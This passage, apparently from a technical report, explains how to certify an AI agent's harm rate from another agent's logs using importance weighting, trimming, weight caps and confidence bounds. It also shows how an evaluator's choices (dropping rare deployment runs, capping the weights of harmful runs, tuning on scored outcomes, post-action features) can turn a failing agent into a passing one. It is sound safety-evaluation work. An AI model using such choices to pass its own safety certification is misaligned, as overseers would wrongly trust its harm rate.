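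The rule doesn't protect against a flaw that all the specifications share. If the log doesn't record whether the logging agent rehearsed its deployments, no covariate set can include the rehearsals, and all 300 specifications may produce similar estimates of the harm rate that are too low.

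## Trimming rules that use no outcomes

An evaluator who wants to trim a log without seeing the harms needs a rule that uses only the weights or propensities. Observational studies have several such rules. In these studies, the propensity score is a person's probability of receiving the treatment, given their recorded features, and trimming keeps people whose score is not too close to 0 or 1. Traskin and Small (2012), in *Defining the Study Population for an Observational Study to Ensure Sufficient Overlap*, call these people marginal patients, whose treatment may depend on where they live or what their doctor thinks.

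The simplest rule keeps everyone whose score lies in a fixed range. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) applies this rule to a study of smoking and blood lead among 3,340 people. It keeps people with scores between 0.05 and 0.6 because the groups hardly overlapped outside those limits. This removes 794 people.

A common-range rule drops anyone whose score is outside the other group's range. Traskin and Small point out that this keeps the study population as large as possible but can leave regions where one group has very few members. The limits also depend on the most extreme scores in each group, so one outlier can keep a whole region in the study.

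A quantile rule drops a fixed share of people, such as the 2% with the lowest scores, regardless of how good the overlap is.

### Choosing the cut-off by variance

Crump, Hotz and colleagues objected in *Moving the Goalposts* (2006) that researchers set these thresholds arbitrarily and knew little about their effects. They proposed keeping the part of the sample that allows the most precise estimate, and published a shorter account in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2009).

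Dropping people makes the sample smaller, which hurts precision, but the people dropped may have been the main source of noise. Suppose a sample is half women and half men, and half of the women were treated. If all outcomes are equally variable, an estimate for the women alone is more precise than one for everybody when fewer than about 9% of the men were treated.

For many groups, write e for the propensity score and let k = 1/(e(1 − e)). This number measures how hard it is to estimate the treatment effect for people with that score. It is 4 when e is 0.5, about 11 when e is 0.1 and about 101 when e is 0.01. Let S be the share of the sample that is kept and T the total of k over the kept people, counted as a fraction of the whole sample. Up to a constant, the variance of the estimated average effect is

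V = T / S²

Now add a thin slice of people with share δ and difficulty k. T rises by kδ and S² rises by about 2Sδ, so V falls only if k/T is less than 2/S. That means

k < 2 × T/S

where T/S is the average difficulty of the people already kept. The best sample therefore contains everyone whose k is at most twice the average k of those kept. Because k depends only on e and is lowest in the middle, the result is a range of scores from α to 1 − α. If nobody's k exceeds twice the average for the full sample, the rule drops nobody.

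For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is about 0.10. Crump and colleagues found that a range of 0.1 to 0.9 was also a good approximation for many other distributions, and they adopted it as their rule of thumb. The exact rule never drops anyone with a score between 0.146 and 0.854, because the average k is at least 4 and so the cut-off for k is at least 8.

The derivation assumes that outcomes have the same variance at every score and under both treatments. Without that assumption, k also contains the outcome variances, and the researcher has to look at outcomes to estimate them. Crump and colleagues use the equal-variance version even when they doubt the assumption, mainly because it keeps outcomes out of the selection and so prevents deliberate bias. They add that nobody can estimate variances well where data are scarce, and that in most applications the variances differ by less than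 a factor of ten.

In their application, the rule dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people from job-training data that economists had often used to test methods of this kind, and it reduced the variance by a factor of about 160,000. The reduction was so large mostly because the effect on the whole sample was very hard to estimate, as most of the untrained people looked nothing like the trainees. Earlier researchers had usually estimated the effect on the trainees only, and the variance in the trimmed sample was 40% of the variance for that effect.

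Crump and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate for the trimmed sample alongside the estimate for everyone, and they don't claim that the remaining 312 people are interesting in themselves. They also suggest trimming when the question is whether a drug harms at least some group of patients. Finding harm among the patients kept is enough to show that it does. A certificate has to show that no group is harmed, and finding no harm among the patients kept doesn't show whether the drug harms the patients dropped.

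### The same rule for one target agent

Certifying an agent involves one population, the target agent's runs, and the only difficulty is with actions that the logging agent took too rarely. Write p for a kind of run's share of the log, q for its share of the target agent's behaviour and w = q/p for its weight. The evaluator estimates the harm rate of each kind separately and combines the rates in proportion to q. If outcomes are equally variable, the variance of the combined rate is proportional to

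V = Σ q w / (Σ q)²

with both sums over the kinds kept. This has the same form as before, with w in place of k. So the rule is to keep a kind of run if its weight is at most twice the average weight, under the target agent, of what is kept.

In the worked example, the average weight under the target agent is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.285 × 1.5 + 0.075 × 7.5, or 1.502. The limit is twice that, 3.00, so the rule drops deployment runs, which have a weight of 7.5. The average for the other two kinds is 1.016, which makes the new limit 2.03, so the file-editing runs stay in with a weight of 1.5. V falls from 1.502 to 1.098.

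Dividing the 10,000 runs by these two values gives an effective sample size of 6,658 before trimming and 9,107 after. The minimum-variance rule trims until the effective sample size is as large as possible. Here it removes the most harmful kind of run and turns a fail into a pass before anyone has seen an outcome.

The range of 0.1 to 0.9 does not carry over to agent logs, because it limits the propensity and not the weight. If the logging agent took an action 1% of the time and the target agent takes it 0.5% of the time, the weight is 0.5 and the action does not need trimming, but the fixed range would still drop it.

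The equal-variance assumption is also much worse for harms than for the outcomes Crump and colleagues had in mind. An event with probability h has variance h(1 − h), which is about 0.003 for read-only runs and 0.09 for deployments, a thirtyfold difference. Using the real variances would make the certificate even less informative, because the rule would drop the file-editing runs as well. The agent would pass based on its read-only runs alone, with a bound of 0.40% and 36% of its behaviour left out. When harms are rare, the kinds of run with low variance are those with little harm, so a rule that uses outcomes to improve precision ends up selecting the safer runs.

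Crump and colleagues also derive a version that reweights people without dropping any. For a single target agent, minimising the variance this way gives every run a weight of 1, which yields the raw harm rate of 0.53%. That is the most precise number in the log, but it measures the agent that produced the log instead of the target agent. Precision is therefore a poor goal when the evaluator can change what is being estimated.

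### Counting the dropped share as harmful

An evaluator can trim and still make a claim about the whole agent by treating everything dropped as harmful. In the example, the kept runs contribute 47.7 / 10,000, or 0.48%, to the harm rate. Adding the dropped share of 7.5% gives about 7.98%, and the agent fails by a wide margin. Accounting for sampling error in the kept runs raises the upper bound to about 8.10%.

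This allowance needs no outcomes, because no harm rate can exceed 100%. It removes the incentive to trim dangerous runs, since leaving them out now raises the bound more than keeping them. It is also harsh, because it discards the log's evidence about deployments, and the bound that used all of that evidence was 1.64%. Trimming with this allowance makes sense mainly where the log contains almost no evidence. If the target agent takes some action in 0.1% of runs and the log contains a single harmless example, that example supports almost no conclusion, and counting the action as harmful adds only 0.1 percentage points to the bound.

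Evidence from outside the log can reduce the allowance for deployments. The kept runs account for 0.60 points of the 1.5% limit, which leaves 0.90 points for deployments. Since deployments make up 7.5% of the agent's behaviour, the limit on their harm rate is about 12%. The agent could therefore pass if new trials showed a rate below that, after accounting for error in the trials. The log can't show this, because ten harms in 100 deployments are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 16%.

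The dropped share may be uncertain. *Causal Effect Estimation after Propensity Score Trimming with Continuous Treatments* (Branson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) treats the proportion of people who remain after trimming as a quantity to estimate, with its own margin of error. An evaluator could present the target agent with 400 recorded situations and note which action it picks in each, without carrying out any of them. If the agent chose to deploy in 30 situations, the estimated dropped share would be 7.5%, with an upper bound of about 9.7%. The certificate should report the upper bound.

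The alternative is to state openly that the certificate covers only the kept runs. It would state that the agent causes harm in less than 1.5% of the runs in which it doesn't deploy, which the bound of 0.65% supports. Such a certificate is true and can be useful, for example to a company that sends every deployment to a human. It doesn't cover an agent whose deployment tool has been switched off, because that agent will do something else in the situations where it would have deployed, and the weights don't account for those actions.

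Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that changing what is estimated can weaken studies intended to influence policy, because the results may not represent the population that policymakers care about. The same problem arises in approval decisions when a regulator reads "0.65%" and approves the agent for all tasks, including those the evaluator did not certify it for.

A restricted certificate also needs a description that its readers can apply. Traskin and Small quote the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, who thought a population defined by propensity scores "likely to have little meaning to other investigators". They start with an ordinary trimming rule and label each person's score as too low, acceptable or too high. They then fit a classification tree, a short series of splits on recorded features, to reproduce the labels as closely as possible. The researcher compares trees of different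 depths and accepts some loss of precision for a simpler description. A variance ratio of 1.5, for instance, means that the tree's population has 1.5 times the variance of the original one.

For an agent, the tree might replace "runs with a weight below 2.03" with "tasks on systems that no customer uses". Anyone running the agent can check the second description before starting a task. Growing the tree uses no outcomes either, so the evaluator can do it before seeing them, provided the features don't reveal harm.

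### What trimming does to the confidence bound

The worked example takes the propensities as known. With estimated propensities, another sample would have put the cut in a slightly different place, so the kept population is uncertain. Crump and colleagues avoid this problem by making claims only about the people their rule kept. Yang and Ding wanted intervals for the population that the true propensities would define. The sharp cut made this difficult because a tiny change in a person's propensity can switch them from fully in to fully out.

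Their solution is smooth trimming, which gives full weight to people well inside the range, almost no weight to people well outside it, and partial weight to people near the edge. They prove that the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on samples redrawn from the data, then gives valid intervals that reflect both sources of uncertainty. Smooth trimming made little difference in the smoking study, where one estimate of the increase in blood lead was 0.646 micrograms per decilitre with a sharp cut and 0.661 or 0.632 with two smooth ones.

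The cut adds little uncertainty to an average effect over the whole kept population. Yang and Ding show that the added uncertainty doesn't vanish for effects on the treated group alone, and that ignoring the error in the estimated scores can make an interval too wide or too narrow. Certification probably resembles estimating an effect on the treated group, because the evaluator reweights the log towards a particular population. An evaluator with accurate logged propensities avoids the problem.

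A wrong propensity model is a more serious problem than an uncertain one. Yang and Ding simulated samples of 500 people whose true propensity scores depended on squared features that the fitted model left out. In the hardest setting, the true effect in the target population was 5.96, but the estimates averaged 8.93 without smoothing and 8.94 with it. In a comparable setting where the model was right, the estimates averaged 6.69, which matched the true effect.

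Even when the propensities are correct, a few very small ones can make the normal approximation inaccurate. Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that if very small propensities are common enough, the weighted estimate has infinite variance and its errors don't follow a normal curve, however large the sample. Heavy trimming makes the errors normal again but biases the estimate by roughly the share of cases dropped multiplied by their average outcome.

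For the deployment runs, that is 7.5% × 10%, or 0.75 percentage points, which is the gap between 1.23% and 0.48%. The evaluator who counts the dropped share as harmful replaces the unknown 10% with 100%. Ma and Wang instead fit a curve to the outcomes of people with small propensities, use it to predict the outcomes of those dropped, and correct the estimate accordingly. To get an interval, they repeat the procedure on many smaller samples drawn from the data. They caution that the correction becomes unreliable when a region contains many people from one group and hardly any from the other, because the curve must then extrapolate beyond the data. The same problem arises for an action that the logging agent never took.

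Ma and Wang also choose the threshold from the data, by balancing the squared bias that trimming adds against the variance it removes. In the example, this principle favors keeping the deployments that the minimum-variance rule would drop. Dropping them adds a squared bias of 0.56 and reduces the variance by only 0.056, both in squared percentage points. Dropping them would be better only if they went wrong less than about 1% of the time.

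This rule is better for certification because it penalizes changes in the answer, but it requires outcomes. Ma and Wang prove that their intervals remain valid in large samples when the threshold is chosen this way. An evaluator could therefore fix the formula in advance and let a program apply it. However, the threshold would no longer be outcome-blind, and a log with ten harms in the critical region is too small to rely on the large-sample result.

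Their example used a single data set of 185 trainees from a job-training programme and 1,157 untrained people. The balanced threshold dropped only five untrained people. Across a range of thresholds, the corrected estimates stayed close to $1,794, the effect on earnings measured in a randomised experiment. Conventional intervals were too narrow and moved with the threshold.

| Rule | Deployment runs in the example | Needs outcomes? |
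|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, 0.1 to 0.9 | dropped | no |
| Common range | kept, because the logging agent deployed at least once | no |
| Quantile, dropping the 1% of runs with the largest weights | dropped | no |
| Minimum variance, equal variances assumed | dropped | no |
| Minimum variance, actual variances | dropped, along with the file-editing runs | yes |
| Bias balanced against variance | kept | yes |

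Of the four rules that need no outcomes, only the common range keeps the deployments, and it would do so even if the log contained only one. An evaluator who keeps them still has few to work with. *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap* (2017) attributes the errors of ordinary confidence intervals to the number of observations in regions with little overlap, which can be very small even when the full sample is large. It proposes using methods designed for small samples. In the example, that means treating the deployments as a sample of 100, whatever the size of the rest of the log.

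### What to write down in advance

A fixed trimming rule must lead two evaluators with the same design data to the same set of runs. "We will trim runs with poor overlap" does not meet this requirement because it leaves most of the choices open.

Even the formula can be ambiguous. Suppose a log contains two kinds of run in proportions 80 to 20, and the target agent produces them equally often, so their weights are 0.625 and 2.5. If the evaluator keeps both, the average weight under the target agent is 1.56, and both weights are under the limit of twice that average. If the evaluator keeps only the first kind, the limit falls to 1.25 and the second kind is excluded. Both results satisfy the rule, but the second drops half of the agent's behaviour. The derivation assumed that each kind was a small share of the runs, which is not the case here. The plan should therefore say either that the evaluator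 picks the set with the smallest V, or that trimming starts from the full log and stops as soon as every remaining kind qualifies.

The threshold must be a number or an equation that produces one, and there must be a way to settle ties. A quantile rule that drops the 2% of runs with the largest weights would remove all 100 deployments and 100 of the 1,900 file-editing runs, which all have the same weight. The choice of which 100 to drop could affect how many of the 19 harms among the file-editing runs remain.

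The order of steps matters because trimming changes the weights. Crump and colleagues' procedure, as Traskin and Small set it out, estimates the propensities, finds the cut-off, drops people outside it, and then re-estimates the propensities among those who remain. In the agent log, dropping the deployments raises the file-editing runs' share from 19% to 19.2% of the log and from 28.5% to 30.8% of the target agent's behaviour, so their weight rises from 1.5 to 1.61. With a fixed limit of 1.6, an evaluator who trims once keeps these runs but would drop them after re-estimating and trimming again. The plan has to state whether the evaluator will re-estimate the propensities and whether they will then trim again.

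Finally, the plan sets the largest dropped share that the evaluator will accept. For a certificate covering the whole agent, dropped behaviour counts as harmful, so an agent can't pass a 1.5% harm limit if the rule drops more than 1.5%. In the example, the kept runs leave room for at most 0.90%, but the evaluator can't know that figure before seeing outcomes, so the plan might allow 0.5%. The harm limit sets no such ceiling for a restricted certificate, so the plan has to set one and commit the evaluator to issuing no certificate if the rule drops more. It also has to include the description of the excluded runs that will appear on the certificate.

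## Weight caps and the direction of their error

Instead of dropping runs, an evaluator can cap the weight of each one. In the worked example, a cap of 5 lowered the estimated harm rate from 1.23% to 0.98% and changed the result from a fail to a pass. Fixing the cap before seeing outcomes would not have prevented this, because a cap can only lower an estimate of harm.

Write Y for the outcome of a run (1 for harm, 0 otherwise), w for its weight and c for the cap. The target agent's harm rate h is the average of wY over the runs that the logging agent might produce. Capping replaces w with c wherever w is larger, so the capped rate h_c falls short by

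h − h_c = E[(w − c)₊ Y]

where (w − c)₊ is the part of the weight above the cap, or zero if the weight is under it. Neither factor can be negative, so h_c is never above h. An evaluator who wants to lower the estimate by dropping deletion runs has to know that deletions are risky. Lowering it with a cap takes no knowledge of agents at all, since a cap of 3 can never give a higher estimate than a cap of 5.

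Hiding the harms from evaluators prevents them from tuning the cap precisely enough to just get a pass. In the example, an evaluator who can see the harms will find that a cap of 6.5 is just low enough, with a bound of 1.49%, and can present it as a light adjustment. A blind evaluator can still pick a low cap and expect it to help the agent pass.

### Capping the safe runs instead

The same arithmetic gives a cap whose error runs the other way. If the log covers everything the target agent does, the weights average 1, so the weighted share of safe runs is 1 − h. Capping the weights of the safe runs can only lower that share, which means that

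h ≤ 1 − E[min(w, c)(1 − Y)]

In the example, 7,976 read-only runs, 1,881 file-editing runs and 90 deployments ended safely. With weights capped at 5, they contribute 6,380.8, 2,821.5 and 450, or 96.52% of 10,000. The harm rate is therefore estimated to be at most 3.48%, compared with 0.98% when the harmful runs were capped. The 2.5-point difference is the share of the target agent's behaviour that the cap cuts off. Capping the safe runs counts this share as harmful, as an evaluator can do with the share dropped by trimming, while capping the harmful runs counts it as harmless. An uncapped estimate would also be 3.48% if 40 of the 100 deployments had gone wrong instead of 10.

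The inequality still holds when overlap fails. Actions that the logging agent never takes are missing from the safe runs, so the formula counts them as harmful too.

When both agents' probabilities are known, the evaluator can calculate the cut-off part exactly, without any outcomes. Here it is 0.01 × (7.5 − 5), or 2.5%. Adding it to the 1.27% upper bound from the capped harms gives 3.77%. The same normal approximation gives an upper bound of 4.26% from the safe runs alone. This bound is higher because the safe runs carry nearly all the weight, so chance variation in how many runs of each kind the log contains adds to the error. When the weights are estimated, the cut-off part is also an estimate and needs its own margin.

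With the allowance included, capping never lowers the estimate, so the only reason to cap is to reduce the uncertainty, which can be a good reason. Suppose the target agent also changes user permissions in 0.1% of its runs, and the logging agent does so in 0.00025%. These runs have a weight of 400, and a log of 10,000 runs will probably contain none of them. The empirical Bernstein bound must still allow for one, which adds about 34 percentage points. A cap of 7.5 with its allowance adds only about 0.1 points to the original bound of 2.55%. But in the original example, a cap of 5 adds 2.5 points and reduces the uncertainty by much less.

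### Normalised weights have no fixed direction

An evaluator might hope to undo the damage by dividing by the sum of the capped weights instead of the number of runs. If λ is the share of behaviour that the cap cuts off and r is the harm rate within it, the estimate becomes

(h − rλ) / (1 − λ)

The capped estimate is below h when r is above h, and above h when r is below h. In the example, r is 10% and the cap lowers the estimate from 1.23% to 1.00%. If every deployment had ended safely, the same cap would have raised it from 0.477% to 0.489%. The evaluator can't tell which case applies without seeing outcomes. Lowering the cap to the smallest weight makes every run count equally, so the estimate becomes the logging agent's own harm rate of 0.53%.

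Normalising biases the estimate even without a cap. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) explain why in *Bootstrapping with Models*. With a single run, the normalised weight is always 1, so the estimate is that run's outcome and describes the logging agent. As the log grows, the estimate moves towards the target agent's value. In a small log, a target agent that is more dangerous than the logging agent therefore tends to look safer than it is, and a more cautious one tends to look worse than it is. Levine and colleagues note that the normalised estimate can have much lower variance and converges to the right answer. This makes it a reasonable best guess, but an evaluator can't correct it for a certificate by adding a margin in a known direction, because the direction of the bias depends on which agent is more dangerous.

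### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Reinforcement learning researchers came to the one-sided argument from the opposite direction, because their outcomes are rewards and they worry about overestimating them. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used records of other policies to compute a guarantee that a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, would perform at or above a stated level. Other methods at the time estimated performance from such records without giving a confidence level.

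The method requires that the return, which is the total reward from a run, is never negative. It multiplies each return by the run's weight, and the average of these weighted returns is the new policy's expected return. A few weighted returns may be enormous, so the method truncates them at a cap. Since no weighted return is negative, truncation can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one.

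The requirement that scores be nonnegative matters when the method is applied to harm. If an evaluator scores a safe run as 1 and a harmful run as 0, the method gives a lower bound on the safe share, and subtracting that bound from 1 gives a valid upper bound on harm. Scoring harm as −1 and everything else as 0 reverses the direction of the error, because capping the weights then shrinks the penalties and makes the agent look better.

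With a single cap c, n runs and permitted error δ, the lower bound has the empirical Bernstein form

m − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the truncated returns. The last term depends on the cap, whereas without truncation it would depend on the largest weighted return that could possibly occur. A higher cap raises m but widens both penalties. The table applies the bound to the safe runs in the worked example, at 95% confidence.

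| Cap | Estimate with harmful runs capped | Behaviour cut off | Estimate with safe runs capped | Upper bound on harm from safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (largest weight 7.5) | 1.23% | 0% | 1.23% | 3.72% |
| 7 | 1.18% | 0.5% | 1.68% | 4.01% |
| 5 | 0.98% | 2.5% | 3.48% | 5.20% |
| 3 | 0.78% | 4.5% | 5.28% | 6.47% |

An evaluator looking for the most favourable upper bound in this table would leave the weights uncapped. In the column with harmful runs capped, the same evaluator would choose the lowest cap available. When safe runs are capped, an evaluator who wants the agent to pass has no reason to cap more than the data require.

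Thomas and colleagues set aside part of the data to choose the cap. They use the returns in that part to predict which cap will give the highest lower bound on the remaining runs, then compute the bound once on those runs with that cap. The tuning therefore uses outcomes, but none of those that enter the bound.

Tuning the cap on the scored runs would break the guarantee, which covers only a cap chosen independently of those runs' outcomes. Suppose a few scored runs have very large weights. If they happened to end safely, a high cap lets them add a lot to the safe share, so the search picks a high cap. If they ended in harm, they add nothing to the safe share under any cap, so the search picks a low cap to reduce the penalties. The search therefore keeps the full effect of good luck on the result while reducing the effect of bad luck.

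A blind evaluator can tune on all the runs by choosing the cap that would give the best bound if every run had ended safely. In most logs nearly every run did end safely, so this cap should be close to the one chosen using real outcomes. In the example, this search also leaves the weights uncapped. The earlier caution about bounds that hold only on average still applies, because the choice of cap depends on the weights.

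Thomas and colleagues applied their method to a digital marketing problem, where a company would want such a bound before risking a new policy. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), states the problem for records from one or more policies, which is closer to the situation of a company whose log spans several versions of an agent.

Hanna and colleagues describe the method as the state of the art at the time but say its guarantee requires too much data for fields such as robotics. They report that another approach by Thomas and co-workers, which resamples the log many times and takes a low percentile of the resulting estimates, used data about ten times more efficiently. They call such bounds "semi-safe" because the bounds only approximate the permitted error rate and have no guarantee for a finite sample. That approximation is hard to rely on when a safety log has only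 ten harms in its critical region.

### Other ways to choose or avoid a cap

The simplest cap is a fixed number. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used a cap of 100 in a simulation of online advertising and 20 on real traffic at Meta. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to recognise which ranking policy had produced each advert shown, which requires no information about clicks. They then used the capped weights to train a model that predicts clicks. Of the five caps they compared in the simulation, 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same error at every level of overlap. A cap of 1 removed all weight above 1, which left the model close to an unweighted one when overlap was low, and it did best only when overlap was high.

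That result suggests the exact number matters little, but only for average error in predicting clicks. Malmir and colleagues' error bound also includes the average amount by which the true weights exceed the cap, the same quantity as the cut-off behaviour above. They point out that with a fixed cap, this error disappears in large samples only if no true weight exceeds the cap.

A percentile rule caps the weights at a chosen percentile of the logged weights, such as the 99th. It does not use outcomes either, but the result can depend on how the software computes percentiles. In the worked example, exactly 1% of the runs have a weight of 7.5, so the 99th percentile falls on the boundary between 1.5 and 7.5. If the software returns the lower value, the estimated harm rate is 0.63%, and the cap cuts off 6% of the target agent's behaviour. If it returns the higher value, the cap changes nothing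 and the estimate stays at 1.23%.

Two recent papers derive the cap from theory. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, choose the cap that minimises an upper bound on the error. The cap should rise with the sample size, because a larger sample can tolerate more variable weights, which makes the bias from capping less necessary. They show that without a cap, cutting the chance of a large error to a tenth can take ten times as many runs, even when the weights have finite variance. With a cap, the required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the reduction.

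For bounded outcomes, the error bounds for untruncated weights depend on the largest possible outcome, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, the sample size and the confidence level. When counting harmful runs, the largest possible outcome for each run is 1, so a weight cap can be set from these quantities without looking at any outcomes. But such a cap is designed to reduce error in either direction, so a certificate that applies it to harmful runs still needs the allowance for the behaviour it cuts off.

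Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, say that earlier methods usually tune the threshold on the data. They give a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error when the propensities are known. Their estimator takes a model's prediction of the outcome and corrects it with the weighted difference between observed and predicted outcomes. Where the weight would exceed the threshold, it uses the prediction alone.

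For an agent, that would mean replacing the evidence from deployments with a model trained mostly on other runs, and the model's prediction could be too high or too low. Mean squared error also depends on how variable the outcomes are and how wrong the model is. To keep the choice of threshold blind to outcomes, an evaluator can fix cautious values for both in advance, rather than estimate them from the harms in the log.

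Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, avoid caps. They use a normalised estimate, which for a rate always lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights, and this makes a cap unnecessary. Their lower bound starts from this estimate and subtracts a term for chance variation in the weights. It then multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 to correct the bias, and subtracts a second term for chance variation in the tasks. They calculate the first term and the factor by repeatedly drawing new actions from the logging policy for the recorded tasks and recomputing the weights. Outcomes affect the bound only through the estimate. An evaluator could therefore calculate the bound's width and decide whether the log is worth using before seeing any outcomes.

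The proof by Kuzborskij and colleagues assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns the reward, as in a classification task with one correct label. Most agent tasks can be done safely in many ways, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands. The bound is also too wide for low harm rates. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the term for chance variation in the tasks is 1.36 percentage points, nearly all of a 1.5% limit, and the other term adds several more points even when the two agents are identical. Kuzborskij and colleagues designed the bound for choosing the best of several policies, and found it tighter than its main competitors in their experiments.

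Some methods tune their settings on the data being scored. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, benchmarked two. One drops the weighted correction when the weight exceeds a threshold, as in Liu and colleagues' estimator, and the other mixes the propensities with uniform random choice to keep the weights small. Both settings come from an estimate of squared bias plus variance on the logged sample, so they depend on that sample's outcomes. The tuning had little effect because the threshold was above the largest weight in 94.9% of configurations.

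| Way of limiting the weights | Reads safety outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Fixed number, as Malmir and colleagues use | no |
| Percentile of the weights | no |
| Minimising an error bound, bounded outcomes (Liang and colleagues) | no, if built from the ingredients above |
| Minimising mean squared error (Liu and colleagues) | no, if variance and model error are fixed in advance |
| No cap, normalised weights (Kuzborskij and colleagues) | only for the estimate, not for the width |
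| Tuning on a separate part (Thomas and colleagues) | yes, but none of those it scores |
| Tuning on the scored runs, as in the two methods Li tested | yes, including those it scores |

### Whether capping improves accuracy

Li's benchmark also tested plain caps, on a problem that companies often face. An organisation with a budget to treat a fixed share of people scores everyone and treats those with the highest scores, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li tested how well a log from one such rule predicts the results of another. The new rule always takes one particular action for each person, so a logged case has a weight of zero if its action differs from the new rule's, and otherwise 1 divided by the logged propensity. Li kept every propensity at 0.02 or above, which limits the weights to 50.

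Li compared weight caps of 5, 10 and 50 with uncapped weights on three data sets in which the true value of every rule was known exactly. One was synthetic, and the other two combined real covariates from a study of infants with simulated outcomes. Caps of 50 and 10 left the average error, as a share of the true value, unchanged to four decimal places, and a cap of 5 raised it by 0.0005. The worst errors didn't improve either, and with a cap of 5 the 99th percentile of the errors rose from 0.078 to 0.085.

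These tests used logging rules that resembled the rule under evaluation, so the weights were modest. Li therefore repeated the tests with other logging rules, including one unrelated to the rule under evaluation, where the largest weights reached 50. The median change was still 0.0000 at every cap, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the settings.

Larger maximum weights tended to go with larger errors. Across 540 settings on five data sets, the rank correlation between the largest weight and the error of the weighted estimate was 0.35, and it ranged from 0.29 to 0.72 within individual data sets. Li attributes the failure of caps to error from many moderately large weights. The largest weight is a symptom of poor overlap, and capping it leaves those other weights in place.

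A small maximum weight does not show that the weighted estimate is accurate when the evaluator has estimated the propensities. Li replaced the true propensities with the overall treatment rate, ignoring everything known about each person. The median largest weight was then only 2.1, so the weights would rarely have reached a cap of 5, but the average error of the weighted estimate tripled, from 0.072 to 0.219. A flexible model of the propensities gave a median largest weight of 11.8 and an even larger error of 0.349. Li calls errors in the propensities the largest source of damage in the benchmark. A cap cannot correct these errors, and they also affect any cap chosen from the estimated weights.

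Li still recommends capping when the weights can exceed 50. Lowering the minimum propensity from 0.02 to 0.005 allowed weights of up to 200, and capping then reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. Li attributes the failure of caps to the weights in those logs already being bounded, and warns that controlling the weights does not make up for a lack of overlap.

Agent logs often meet the condition for capping, because long runs multiply many probability ratios together. But Li's measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so a cap can reduce the measure while lowering the estimate of harm. The small average effect of a cap of 5 also doesn't carry over to safety logs. That cap changed the estimate in only 11% of settings in the first set of tests, but in the worked example it removes a fifth of the estimated harm, because the rare deployments it caps account for most of the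 weighted harm.

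## Choosing covariates, and the case for using some outcome data

An evaluator with complete and correct logged propensities doesn't need covariates to get the weights right. The choice of covariates matters when the evaluator has to estimate the propensities, or when they are based on a summary of the situation instead of everything the agent saw. An agent's full context may run to thousands of words and never occur twice. The evaluator therefore describes it with a few features, such as the type of task and the available tools, and counts how often the agent took each action given those features. The resulting weights are right only if the omitted features don't matter.

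### How different features change the estimate

Suppose the propensities are missing from the log in the worked example. Half of the 10,000 tasks concern customer-facing systems, and half concern internal systems. The logging agent was careful with customer-facing systems and deployed to them only 10 times, and to internal ones 90 times. Five deployments of each kind ended in harm. The target agent is less careful and would deploy in 7.5% of tasks of either kind.

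If the evaluator ignores who uses the system, every deployment gets a weight of 7.5 and the estimated harm rate is 1.23%, as before. If the evaluator includes this feature, the estimated propensity of deploying is 0.2% on customers' systems and 1.8% on internal ones, so the weights are 37.5 and 4.2. With the other runs' weights unchanged, the estimated harm rate rises to 2.56%. The feature is a confounder because it affects both what the logging agent did and whether harm followed, and omitting it cuts the estimated harm rate by more than half.

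Now suppose that the two halves of the log differ only in whether the company switched on an instruction that discourages deployment. It did so for a random half of the tasks, and the instruction has no effect on what happens once the agent deploys. The agent again deployed 10 times in one half and 90 times in the other, but this time 1 and 9 of these deployments, respectively, ended in harm. The estimate is 1.23% whether or not the instruction is included as a feature. Including it raises the standard error from 0.25 to 0.40 percentage points and the upper bound from 1.64% to 1.89%, because half of the weight now rests on ten runs. If two of the ten harms had fallen among those ten runs instead of one, the estimate with the feature would have been 1.56%.

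In statistics, an instrument is a feature that affects only the action. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) cites existing advice to leave instruments out of the covariates. Including one can also amplify the bias from an unrecorded confounder.

Features recorded after the action can distort the estimate more. Suppose the log notes whether somebody restored a backup after the run, and this happened after ten deployments, eight of them harmful, and ten harmless file edits. Half of these runs are deployments, so the estimated propensity of deploying among them is 50%, and each of the eight harmful deployments gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 7.5. The estimated harm rate falls to 0.66%.

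| Feature | What it affects | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it | Effective sample size with it (6,658 without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the system | action and harm | 1.23%, too low | 2.56%, correct | about 4,000 |
| Setting that discourages deployment | action only | 1.23%, correct | 1.23%, correct but less precise | about 4,000 |
| Backup restored afterwards | nothing, since it follows the action | 1.23%, correct | 0.66%, too low | about 6,400 |

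In a run with many steps, a record can come after one action and before the next. For example, if the agent's third command produces an error message, the agent sees it before choosing the fourth. The evaluator should use the message when estimating the propensity of the fourth command but not of the third.

### Why adding every feature fails

Including everything recorded before each action makes it more believable that no confounder is missing, which matters because a missing confounder can produce a false pass. But as D'Amour and colleagues show, extra features also make the action easier to predict, and overlap fails when the action is too predictable.

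They study strict overlap, which means that the propensity of every case lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. This sounds like a condition on individual cases, but it also limits how much the two groups can differ overall. If half of the cases received the treatment and there are p features, strict overlap implies

average difference in feature means ≤ √(λB / p), where B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4

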